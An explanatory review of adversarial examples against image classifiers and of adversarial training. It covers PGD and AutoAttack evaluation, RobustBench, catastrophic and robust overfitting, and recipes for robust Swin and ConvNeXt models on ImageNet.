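# Adversarially trained image classifiers: robustness, lost accuracy and resistance to new kinds of attack

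## Adversarial examples and how robust accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "lion" or "container ship". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person would still give the original label. The alteration can be so slight that the two pictures look identical. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly makes adversarial examples against the network as it trains and teaches it to label them correctly. This makes the network much harder to fool with the kinds of alteration used in training, but somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. It is harder to establish whether the network is also protected against other kinds of alteration. Any answer depends on measuring the share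 of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, and researchers have often measured this incorrectly.

### The first reports

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in this literature, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then divides by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1.

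Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the exact smallest change is impractical for a deep network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to approximate it. This produced an adversarial example for every picture they tried, on every network. They made AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

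Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Harmful changes are rare, so an attacker has to search for them, but some also work on other networks. The examples that Szegedy and colleagues made against a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units on 20.3% of images, while stronger random noise fooled it on none. More than a decade later, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes adversarial examples in much the same way, as well-crafted small changes to natural pictures.

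### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear model. Suppose the classifier computes a score by multiplying each of the n input values by a weight and adding up the results: s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker may move every value by at most ε. The best move is to raise a value by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where its weight is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the score moves by

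ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × (mean absolute weight).

If n = 150,528, the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε = 4/255, so that each value moves by 4 steps out of 255, the score shifts by about 23.6. In a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 10 means more than 99.99% confidence in one class. Lowering that score by 23.6, to −13.6, produces even greater confidence in the other class.

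If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. When every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √n, or about 0.06. The attacker's shift is √n times as large as the typical shift from noise of the same size, here 388 times, so the attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs.

A deep network can be treated as roughly linear close to a given picture. The gradient of the loss (the number that training reduces) with respect to the input gives the local weights, and the attack shifts each input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It is exact for a simple logistic classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and it raised that classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. On a deeper network for all ten digits, the same ε caused errors on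 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A far smaller step, ε = 0.007, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, gave to a photograph.

The linear argument does not fully explain deep networks. It assumes that a picture and its adversarial counterpart lie in a region where the network behaves as one linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this assumption and found that the two did not lie in such a region, and that the network was more non-linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The arithmetic still shows how changes too small to see can have a large effect. The success of the one-step attack also shows that local gradients are a good guide, but they are imperfect, which matters for testing.

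### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means nothing without a threat model: a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know of the classifier. Most work limits the size of the change δ, the difference between the altered and the original picture, with an ℓp norm and a radius ε. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, test at these three radii for pictures of 224 × 224 pixels:

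| Norm | Size of a change δ | Radius | What the radius permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 4/255 | every value moves by up to 4 steps of 255 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 2 | every value moves by about 1.3 steps, or four values go from 0 to 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 75 | every value moves by about an eighth of a step, or 75 values go from 0 to 1 |

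None of these sets contains another. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ limit produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing four values from 0 to 1 stays within the ℓ2 limit, but each change is more than sixty times the ℓ∞ limit. A network can therefore withstand ℓ∞ attacks but fail against ℓ1 attacks.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker, without the weights, may query the network with images and use its output scores, or make adversarial examples on their own model and hope that these transfer, meaning that they also fool the target network. White-box tests are the usual standard because a defence that depends on secret weights is vulnerable to transferred examples.

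The size of ε can also change the result of a comparison between models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, cite one earlier study that found transformers (networks built on attention, which lets each part of a picture draw on other parts) more robust than convolutional networks, and another that found no difference. They attribute the conflict to different values of ε. To address this, they plot accuracy against ε by searching for the smallest change that flips each picture's label.

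Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck", and the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255. ImageNet is much harder, with photographs in 1,000 classes, including 50,000 set aside for validation, and the usual ℓ∞ radius is 4/255.

Three families of classifier recur in work on ImageNet. ViT, the vision transformer, cuts the picture into separate patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and uses attention to relate every patch to every other. Swin restricts attention to local windows and merges patches between stages, so later layers cover larger areas. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network without attention, which slides small filters over the picture and shrinks the result step by step.

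### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share on which it stays correct for every change that the threat model allows. *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* (2020), the paper on the leaderboard site, lists an undefended CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255.

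Nobody can check every allowed change. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues behind that site, notes that calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for ℓp limits even with a single-layer network. Testers instead run attacks and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack may break pictures that the first one didn't. A published robust accuracy of 60% therefore means "at most 60%", and how close it is to the true figure depends on the attack. Mathematical certification gives a lower bound, but often a very loose one.

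The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also used in adversarial training. It takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result back into the allowed set if it has left it, and repeats. PGD commonly fails for two reasons. The first is a badly chosen step size, which makes the loss level off early, so that extra steps do not help. The second is a misleading gradient. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Multiplying all the model's class scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same but makes p round to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the model looks robust, although it is as easy to fool as before.

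Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that nearly all entries of the gradient were zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and that dividing the scores by a constant made PGD effective again. Another defence had 89.48% accuracy against an attack that used cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% against an attack that used a better loss.

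### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. An image counts against the classifier's robust accuracy if any of the four attacks succeeds.

The first is APGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If too few steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far. This deals with badly chosen step sizes, but vanishing gradients can still defeat the attack. It was the strongest of the set against classifiers with a random component.

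The second, APGD on a targeted margin loss, deals with those. For a chosen wrong class t and correct class y it maximises

(z_t − z_y) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2),

where z stands for a class score and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflated confidence no longer hides the gradient. The attack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores in turn.

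The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves a picture across the boundary between the correct class and a target class, rather than raising a loss within a fixed radius. It uses a linear approximation of that boundary, based on the gradients of the scores rather than of a loss. FAB succeeds on some pictures where both versions of APGD fail.

The last attack in the set, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. Because it uses no gradients, it can reveal that a model is vulnerable even when the model's gradients are useless.

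Four of the models that Croce and Hein tested show how the relative strength of the attacks varies from model to model. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, so the lowest figure for each model marks the strongest attack. The perturbation limit is ε = 4/255 for the ImageNet model and about 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted margin | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
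|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 33.38 |
| Level-set training (CIFAR-10) | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| k-Winners-Take-All (CIFAR-10) | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

For the ImageNet model, a convolutional network with ordinary adversarial training, the targeted attack accounts for nearly all the successful attacks. The level-set model has the vanishing gradient described above. In k-Winners-Take-All, each layer keeps only its largest activations, so the output jumps as the input changes and the gradient is a poor guide for an attack. FAB did not fool that model on any image, and random search was the most successful attack. Across 49 models without a random component, AutoAttack gave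 lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight.

AutoAttack's result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, the k-Winners-Take-All model's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, since random search should not beat an attack with useful gradients.

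### RobustBench and its test images

RobustBench is a public leaderboard and a collection of downloadable robust classifiers, scored with AutoAttack at fixed radii. To keep the scores reliable, it restricts which models may enter. A model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, which rules out defences such as rounding the input to a few levels. It must always give the same output for the same picture. It may not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing gradients through the model would then be very hard or require a great deal of computation. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained weights, though not necessarily with the public. RobustBench accepts models with certified robustness. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lower robust accuracy.

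These rules exclude whole classes of defence, including those that add randomness or adapt to each picture at test time. Croce and colleagues accept this bias to get reliable numbers. They also say that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, where an attacker need not stay within an ℓp limit.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that the test is unrealistically strong. At a radius of 8/255, AutoAttack alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. The objection is reasonable for a deployed system with a detector in front of the classifier, but RobustBench scores the classifier alone and uses a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet.

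Measured robust accuracy also depends on which pictures are tested. For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a fixed selection of 5,000 validation pictures, and its leaderboard gives the robust Swin-L, the large Swin model, 59.56% under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the same model at 62.3%, with the same attack and radius, on a random sample of 1,000 validation pictures. Chance could explain the gap, because at an accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about ±3 points for 1,000 pictures and ±1.4 points for 5,000. The gap is still large enough to reverse a ranking if scores from different sets of pictures are compared. On the sample of 1,000, the large ConvNeXt reached 60.1%, which is 2.2 points behind Swin-L on the same pictures but half a point ahead of Swin-L's leaderboard score.

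## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training lowers the loss on adversarial versions of those pictures instead. At first, developers made these versions with the one-step fast gradient sign method. The method in general use comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which stated the task as a single optimisation problem and used PGD to solve it approximately.

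### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues look for the weights θ that solve

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is a picture, y its correct label, L the loss, S the set of changes that the threat model allows, and E an average over pictures. The inner maximisation is the attacker's task, which is to find the allowed change that raises this network's loss most on this picture. The outer minimisation is the developer's task, which is to choose weights that keep the loss low even then.

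If the inner maximum is low enough, no allowed change to a picture can alter its predicted label. For cross-entropy loss, a maximum below log 2 (about 0.69) is enough, because the correct class then always has a probability above one half. This guarantee does not cover changes outside the allowed set S. Computing the exact maximum is also infeasible, so training uses the highest loss that an attack finds.

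### One training step

With PGD as the attack and an ℓ∞ limit of ε, one update of the weights goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their labels, typically a few hundred.
2. Shift every colour value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
3. Run the shifted pictures through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value.
4. Move each value by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
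5. Clip the result: bring any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken k steps.
7. Compute the gradient of the loss on the final pictures with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

If ε = 4 and α = 2, a colour value of 100 in the original picture can range from 96 to 104 and moves by 2 at each step. With no random shift, three positive gradients in a row take it to 102, then 104, then 106, which clipping brings back to 104. If the signs are instead +, + and −, it goes to 102, 104 and back to 102. The sign can change because the attack recomputes the gradient at each new point, where all the other colour values have moved too. With a random shift of −3, the value starts at 97, and three positive gradients take it to 103.

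For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. They saw no benefit in attacking a picture from several random starts within one update, since the picture gets a new start each time it is used in training. They compared three ways of training the same wide ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. The figures are percentage accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test pictures.

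| Training pictures | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Altered by the one-step attack | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Altered by seven-step PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Training on the one-step attack gave no protection against PGD.

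The training loop has changed little since. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) still call adversarial training the dominant approach, and their own method takes several PGD steps from a uniformly random start. Their attack, however, maximises the shift in the numbers from which the network derives both its label and its confidence, rather than the loss. They chose this target because several established methods improved robust accuracy but made the network's uncertainty a worse guide to which of its answers were wrong. The original objective rewards low loss under attack and does not directly reward the network for signalling when it is likely to be wrong.

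### Why an approximate worst case can be enough

The worst change to a picture depends on the weights, but each training update treats the altered picture as fixed. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. If the loss is smooth enough and exactly one allowed change, δ*, raises the loss the most, then the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at the altered picture, x + δ*. The developer can therefore hold δ* fixed for a small enough update.

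A toy case with one weight w and two allowed changes, A and B, shows why adversarial training works and how it can fail. Let the loss be (w − 1)² under A and (w + 1)² under B. At w = 0.5 the losses are 0.25 and 2.25, so B is the worst change. Training on B lowers w, say to 0.4, and the worst-case loss falls to 1.96. If the attack finds only A, training raises w instead. At w = 0.6 the loss under A is down to 0.16 but the loss under B is up to 2.56, so the network is less robust even though its training loss fell.

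Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Common components such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues reasonably treat this as a technicality, because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local maximum, a change that no small adjustment makes worse, and S may contain a much worse one. Mądry and colleagues respond that the theorem still applies to the part of S where the change PGD found is the worst. The update therefore makes progress against that change, but the argument does not cover the rest of S.

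Another problem arises when two changes tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues infer from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any worst change lowers the worst-case loss, provided that this gradient is not zero, but the toy case is a counterexample. At w = 0 both losses equal 1 and neither gradient is zero, yet moving w in either direction raises one of the losses above 1.

The case for training on PGD examples rests largely on experiments. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test pictures. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. If most local maxima are about equally bad, it matters little which one the attack finds. The loss on adversarial examples also fell steadily during training. These results don't rule out rare changes to a picture that would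 raise the loss much more but that gradient methods seldom find.

Adversarial training can fail to produce a useful classifier even with a perfect attack, because the lowest worst-case loss the network can reach may still be high. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD examples of handwritten digits, the networks ended up giving the same answer for every picture, although the same networks became accurate with ordinary training.

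### What each update costs

Most of the computation in training goes into gradient passes, in which the computer runs a batch forward through the network and then works backwards to get the gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per update. Adversarial training with a k-step attack needs k + 1 passes, k to alter the pictures and one to update the weights. Seven-step PGD training therefore takes about eight times as much computation per update as ordinary training.

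Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report timings in *Fast is better than free* that closely match this count. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on one graphics card until each reached 45% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training method | Gradient passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" | 1 | 13.08 | 80 | 17.44 |
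| One-step, random start | 2 | 25.36 | 15 | 6.34 |
| Seven-step PGD | 8 | 104.94 | 10 | 17.49 |

"Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the images and the weights in the same backward pass and updates both at once. It repeats each batch several times so that the changes to the images can build up. Each update takes no more computation than in ordinary training, but here the method needed so many more epochs that it was no faster than PGD. One-step training was by far the fastest.

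Training time also depends on more than the number of attack steps. Mądry and colleagues' original code, with a different network, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, or more than three days. Wong and colleagues cut PGD training to under 18 minutes by using lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises and then falls. Developers already used both techniques to speed up ordinary training.

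### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

One-step training needs only two passes instead of eight, but it can fail completely. The wide ResNet that Mądry and colleagues trained this way scored 95.1% on one-step examples, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered pictures, but 0.0% under PGD. The network had lowered its training loss by becoming one on which the one-step attack works badly, rather than by becoming robust.

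Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, a reasonably robust network drops to 0% accuracy under PGD, even on its own training pictures, while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. They attribute this to the lack of variety in the attack's changes. When the attack takes one step of size ε from the original picture, a colour value of 100 with ε = 4 becomes 96 or 104, and almost never anything in between. The network learns to handle those extremes, but when Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed network, the harmful changes tended to lie between the original value and the limit.

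They therefore started the attack from a random point. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, starting from the original picture gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD, and starting from a random point gave 44.01%. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised this to 46.06%, but with a step of 16/255, or 2ε, it fell back to 0.00%. The long step may be harmful because it cancels the effect of the random start. For the colour value of 100 with ε = 4, a step of 5 from a random start at 97 leads to 102, which is inside the range. A step of 8, or 2ε, leads to 105, which clipping reduces to 104. A step of this length ends at 96 or 104 from every possible start, so the random start no longer adds variety.

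*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains the benefit of a random start differently. The linear approximation behind the one-step attack is more accurate for smaller changes, and a random start makes the final change smaller on average. With a step of 1.25ε, a colour value ends up about 0.86ε from its original instead of a full ε. The paper also reports that a random start no longer prevents the collapse when ε is larger, which would be hard to explain if variety were all that mattered.

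In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), even training with random starts collapsed after around 15,000 batches. Training without random starts recovered from each collapse and kept its robustness when a few batches of PGD examples were used whenever a collapse occurred. This suggests that random starts help but are not essential.

The usual precaution is to watch for the collapse during training. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training pictures and stop if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping early only partly rescues a failing run. When training started from the original picture, it raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 38.86%, but clean accuracy was 71.14%, compared with 85.32% for the run with random starts. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, addresses the cause by adding a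 term to the loss that keeps gradients at neighbouring points aligned, so that a single step remains a reliable way to find adversarial examples. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) argues that such remedies can take as long as multi-step training, which removes the reason for using a single step.

When one-step training does not collapse, the robustness appears to be real. Wong and colleagues checked this on handwritten-digit networks small enough for an exhaustive mathematical search of the allowed changes. At a radius of 0.1, they proved robust accuracy of 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. One-step training fell behind on CIFAR-10, where its best result was 46.06%, against 50.69% for seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups.

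### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call robust overfitting. The network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on pictures it has seen but gets worse at resisting them on new ones. Their paper, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training and measured robust accuracy on test pictures throughout. That accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Meanwhile, the loss on adversarial versions of the training pictures kept falling.

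Developers need different checks for the two failures. Catastrophic overfitting is visible on the training pictures, where accuracy under PGD drops to zero. Robust overfitting can be detected only on pictures kept out of training. It also seems very general. Rice and colleagues found it on four datasets, under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, with one-step and multi-step attacks, and in both large and small networks. On ImageNet, they continued training a publicly released model, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%, though the final figure varied by about nine points.

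Their remedy is early stopping. They set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, tracked robust accuracy on these, and kept the weights from the point where it was highest. For a ResNet-18, a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test pictures, almost the same as the 53.3% at the true peak. The common remedies for ordinary overfitting did less well when training ran to the end. Masking out part of each picture gave 51.2%, blending pairs of pictures gave 50.9%, and penalizing large weights gave 44.8%. Only adding 500,000 pictures labelled by another classifier clearly improved on early stopping. Robust accuracy in that run peaked at 59.8%, but it fluctuated so much that it averaged 52.9% at the end.

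Choosing when to stop training can improve robust accuracy more than changing the method. TRADES, which balances error on clean pictures against error under attack, had seemed a substantial advance over PGD training, with 56.6% robust accuracy. But when Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best point, it scored 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, it also declined, to 49.4%. They used the test pictures to choose the best stopping point, which inflates both methods' best scores, but this effect is far too small to explain the drop from 57.7% to 48.6% when PGD training runs to the end.

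Rice and colleagues could not fully explain why more training harms robustness to attacks on new pictures. Sournac and colleagues list later methods meant to make robustness carry over better to new pictures. These include AWP, which perturbs the weights as well as the pictures during training, and SEAT, which combines versions of the same network.

### The ResNet-50 baseline on ImageNet

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined whether robust networks make better starting points for other visual tasks, and found that they often do. A ResNet-50 from the paper became a common reference point for ImageNet, although the researchers were not trying to set a record for robustness. They trained it for 90 epochs from random weights, using three attack steps of size 2ε/3 per update. Together, these steps add up to 2ε, just enough to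 move a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update took four gradient passes, so the training needed about as much computation as 360 epochs of ordinary training.

RobustBench lists this network at 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% under AutoAttack at 4/255. An undefended ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% under the same attack. The adversarially trained network was therefore 12.5 points less accurate on ordinary pictures, and it still misclassified nearly two thirds of the pictures under attack. Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with a one-step attack, had done somewhat worse, with 55.45% clean accuracy and 30.18% under PGD, an easier test than AutoAttack. But it had trained for only 15 epochs, so the single step may not be the reason. By 2023, Singh and colleagues had reached 50.2% under AutoAttack with a small ConvNeXt, using two attack steps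 per update instead of three.

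## Robust Swin and ConvNeXt classifiers on ImageNet

In 2020, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 34.96% under AutoAttack. By 2023, two groups had trained Swin and ConvNeXt models of about 88 million weights that scored above 56% in the same test, and a Swin more than twice that size reached 59.56%. Both groups kept the min-max objective and a PGD-type attack of two or three steps, but they changed the network, its starting weights, the training images and the length of training. Because they made these changes together, more comparisons are needed to tell which ones raised the scores and whether the architecture was one of them.

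### The ARES recipe

Liu and colleagues trained their models for ARES-Bench, a comparison of 55 ImageNet classifiers. They used the same attack as Salman and colleagues, three PGD steps of size 2ε/3 with ε = 4/255. The other settings resemble those for ordinary training of the same networks. Reznik and colleagues, who later compared four of these models with human judgement, report that Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the size of the update for each weight. The learning rate followed a cosine curve. A ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and a simpler optimiser. Each update takes four gradient passes, so 300 epochs need about as much computation as 1,200 epochs of ordinary training. The equivalent figure for Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 is 360.

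The recipe also includes several techniques to reduce overfitting. RandAugment applies random transformations to each picture, such as slanting it or changing its contrast. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, so a blend of 70% lion and 30% container ship has a target of 0.7 for "lion" and 0.3 for "container ship". Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights, which fluctuates less than the weights themselves.

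Liu and colleagues added these one at a time to a small Swin (Swin-S), starting from random weights. They tested each version on 1,000 randomly chosen validation images, so one percentage point corresponds to ten images.

| Training of Swin-S | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the techniques | 73.9 | 48.7 |
| + RandAugment | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| + Mixup | 76.4 | 54.9 |
| + label smoothing | 76.9 | 55.4 |
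| + weight averaging | 76.6 | 55.6 |

Mixup accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points. The other techniques each added between two and ten correctly classified pictures, which could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues found that weight averaging had little or no effect on robustness, and that moderate changes to label smoothing had none. The two groups got different results for weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 lowered Swin-S's score by 1.7 points, whereas Singh and colleagues saw no effect when they varied it around their usual value of 0.05.

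Liu and colleagues attribute the gain from augmentation to less overfitting. This is plausible, because robust overfitting badly damaged earlier models. But Mixup, which blends pictures, did not eliminate overfitting on CIFAR-10, where Rice and colleagues got a better result by stopping training early, so its large effect here may depend on the dataset and the network.

### Starting from an ordinary classifier

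Singh and colleagues aimed for high robustness with shorter training. They started from a published model that already had good clean accuracy from ordinary training on ImageNet, then trained it adversarially on the same dataset. Their attack was two steps of APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. They also used RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix (which pastes part of one picture into another), random erasing (which blanks out a rectangle), label smoothing and weight averaging. As a form of early stopping, they kept the weights from the epoch that did best under attack on 4,000 separate pictures.

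They also changed the network's first stage. A standard ConvNeXt begins with a patch stem, which cuts the picture into 56 × 56 squares of 4 × 4 pixels and converts each square into a list of features. Only later layers can relate neighbouring pixels that fall in different squares. They replaced the patch stem with a ConvStem, which has two convolutions with windows 3 pixels wide that move 2 pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap. The output is still a 56 × 56 grid, but each position now draws on a 7 × 7 pixel area that overlaps the areas around it. In ConvNeXt-T, the smallest version, this adds 2.9% to the computation and 0.1% to the number of weights. ViT has patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so its ConvStem needs four convolutions and adds 8.1% to the computation of a ViT-S.

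No trained models with a ConvStem were available to start from, so Singh and colleagues gave the new stem random weights, copied the remaining layers from a published model, and trained the whole network for another 50 or 100 epochs with heavy augmentation but without adversarial examples. This step seems to matter. When they skipped it for ConvNeXt-T, the version with their chosen ConvStem scored 46.2% under attack, slightly less than the 46.5% of the version with a patch stem. With it, the ConvStem version scored 47.5%.

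They then built up the recipe in stages for several small networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 4/255, in per cent.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S + ConvStem | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, random crops only, 50 epochs | 64.2 / 37.6 | 64.0 / 37.1 | 62.8 / 34.4 | 61.5 / 31.8 |
| + start from an ordinary model | 69.1 / 42.2 | 69.4 / 41.6 | 71.2 / 44.3 | 66.8 / 39.1 |
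| + heavy augmentation | 69.1 / 47.5 | 71.0 / 46.5 | 69.9 / 44.0 | 65.2 / 39.2 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.7 / 49.5 | 72.4 / 48.6 | 72.5 / 48.1 | 69.2 / 44.0 |

ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem gained 11.9 points of robust accuracy, with 4.6 from better initialization, 5.3 from augmentation and 2.0 from longer training. For the ViTs, augmentation added nothing within 50 epochs, but they gained four to five points when training continued to 300. Singh and colleagues' explanation is that augmentation makes the learning problem harder, so training takes longer, especially for networks like ViT. The gain credited to each change depends on the order in which the changes were added. For example, a network with heavy augmentation might gain more from extra epochs than one without it, and the table cannot separate the two effects.

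By the end, the ConvStem had added about one point of robust accuracy to ConvNeXt-T and four to ViT-S. It made almost no difference to the larger ConvNeXt-B after 50 epochs, where the two versions scored 54.38% and 54.34%, a gap of two images out of 5,000. It helped much more against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which were not used to train any of these models.

### Why heavy augmentation can fail from a random start

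Heavy augmentation had caused trouble in adversarial training before. Singh and colleagues cite one group whose ViTs collapsed unless the augmentation increased gradually, and another whose ConvNeXt training diverged. When Singh and colleagues tried to train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation, that failed too. Their explanation is that adversarial training on ImageNet is a difficult optimisation problem in which runs can fail completely, and that a low loss on clean images helps the network through the first stages.

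The training objective may provide a more specific reason. A network that ignores the picture and gives all 1,000 classes the same probability always has a cross-entropy loss of log 1,000, about 6.9. No attack can raise that loss, because the output never changes. To do better, the network must find features that help identify objects and withstand the attack. A network with random weights has none, and the attack can alter pictures so that the first weak features it learns mislead it. Augmentation makes robust features harder to find, because it blends pictures, blanks out parts of them and makes the labels less definite. Ignoring the picture may then give the lowest loss that training can reach, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' very small networks on handwritten digits. An ordinary classifier already has useful features, and adversarial training can strengthen those that resist the attack.

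If this explanation is right, a gentler start should also prevent the failure, and there is some evidence that it does. Singh and colleagues mention a ViT-B that started from random weights and coped with heavy augmentation over 300 epochs, a schedule long enough for the learning rate to rise more slowly at the beginning. Liu and colleagues' Swin-S also started from random weights and gained 6.2 points from RandAugment and Mixup together, though that mixture was milder than Singh and colleagues' because it had no pasting or erasing.

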